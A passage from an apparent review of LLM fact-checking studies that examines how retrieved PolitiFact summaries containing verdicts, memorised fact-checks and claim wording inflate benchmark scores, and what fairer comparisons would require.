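| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | 0.91 |

Without search or summaries, the standard models scored between 0.14 and 0.32, and reasoning models scored about 0.06 higher on average. GPT-4o labelled 27% of the claims correctly, though every "not enough information" answer counted as an error. Always answering "false" would have been correct for 31%.

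Most of the claims are older than the models, and PolitiFact's articles are public, so many of the articles were probably in the training data. But if the models could recall the published ratings, their scores would have been far higher. A rough memory of how a story ended may be enough to choose between true and false, but apparently not between six labels.

Web search helped much more. DeVerna and colleagues call its gains moderate, which is fair across providers, but GPT-4o's macro F1 rose by 0.50. GPT-4o linked to the PolitiFact article about the claim in 46% of its answers, and in 72% of the answers that contained any link. Gemini gained nothing from search and almost never cited a page. Later versions seem to cite sources more often, since *CommunityFact* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash gave at least one source in 99% of its predictions, compared with 53% for GPT-5-nano.

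Each summary ended with the words "PolitiFact verdict" and the rating, and the summary of the claim under test was among the top six 98% of the time. The models could therefore answer by finding the summary that was about the claim and repeating its label. GPT-4o did this correctly for 86% of the claims, and Llama 3.2 3B for 41%.

DeVerna and colleagues conclude that LLMs are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by their reasoning. Their experiment can't support that, because the summaries included the verdict and the models hardly needed to reason. Testing this would require the same summaries without the verdict, and Politi-Fact-Only comes close to doing that. Small models that had the journalist's facts but not the conclusion scored between 0.20 and 0.26, and even RAV with a 70-billion-parameter model reached only 0.38.

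### Looking up old verdicts as a service

The score of 0.90 is a good result for looking up existing fact-checks. Such a service would be useful because politicians repeat their talking points and old photos come back with new captions, like the one that supposedly showed Indiana. A reader who asks a chatbot about a rumour that PolitiFact settled in 2019 is better off with PolitiFact's answer than with the chatbot's own. DeVerna and colleagues' method is also inexpensive to run and works with nearly any model of moderate size.

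The lookup was easier in their test than it would be in practice, because they searched with PolitiFact's own wording of each claim. People paraphrase and exaggerate claims, and *Face the Facts!* found that search methods then rank the right article lower.

Claims that have no fact-check yet are a more serious problem. The prompt told the models to answer "not enough information" if the summaries were irrelevant, but they sometimes gave a verdict when the right summary was missing and sometimes abstained when it was present. The search failed for only about 3% of the claims, so these errors barely affected the scores. Real users would submit many new claims, and the system might give a new claim the verdict of a similar old one. DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test breaking news.

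The choice of sources could also make some users trust such a service less. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, a summary of the study, notes that nearly 99% of the cited sources had a good reliability rating but that the mix leaned left. DeVerna and colleagues estimated the lean from the political make-up of each site's Twitter audience, and it remained when they left out PolitiFact.

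### Leakage in comparisons with trained models

Any effect of memorised claims or published fact-checks would have favoured HiSS, the prompted method, in its comparisons with CofCED. Yang and colleagues had limited CofCED to reports published before the fact-check, while HiSS searched Google years later with only a keyword filter. GPT-3.5's training data may also have included many of the Snopes and PolitiFact articles, which CofCED's much smaller DistilBERT is less likely to have memorised. HiSS's lead might be smaller on new claims.

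Trained models can also rely on the wording of claims as a shortcut. On RAWFC and LIAR-RAW, encoders trained on the claims alone scored within two points of GPT-3.5 when it was given no evidence. Whatever GPT-3.5 had memorised helped it about as much as learned phrasing helped the encoders. Phrasing changes as new topics and kinds of posts replace old ones, so the encoders' scores could also fall on new claims.

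A trained model can look immune to leaked evidence because it ignores evidence. Lu and Setiawan trained a small classifier on Qwen3-14B's internal activations. On AVeriTeC it did slightly better with the claim alone than with evidence (a macro F1 of 0.63 against 0.61). Adding pages published after the claim changed its accuracy by only one point, whereas the prompted Qwen had gained six. When they reduced the classifier's input to two numbers, the later pages improved its recognition of true claims by 5 points instead of 1.5, though this is within the variation between training runs.

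Hybrid systems can inherit both shortcuts. In L-Defense and G-Defense, anything GPT-3.5 has memorised about a claim can reach the trained judge through the arguments, and the judge also takes the claim's wording as input. A fair comparison would therefore test every system on claims that postdate all of their training data, use a web snapshot from before the fact-checks, and report each system's score on the claim alone. Without the claim-only score, a high score is hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81% on AVeriTeC from the claim alone, which could reflect memorised verdicts, background knowledge of the subject or recognition of wording typical of false claims.
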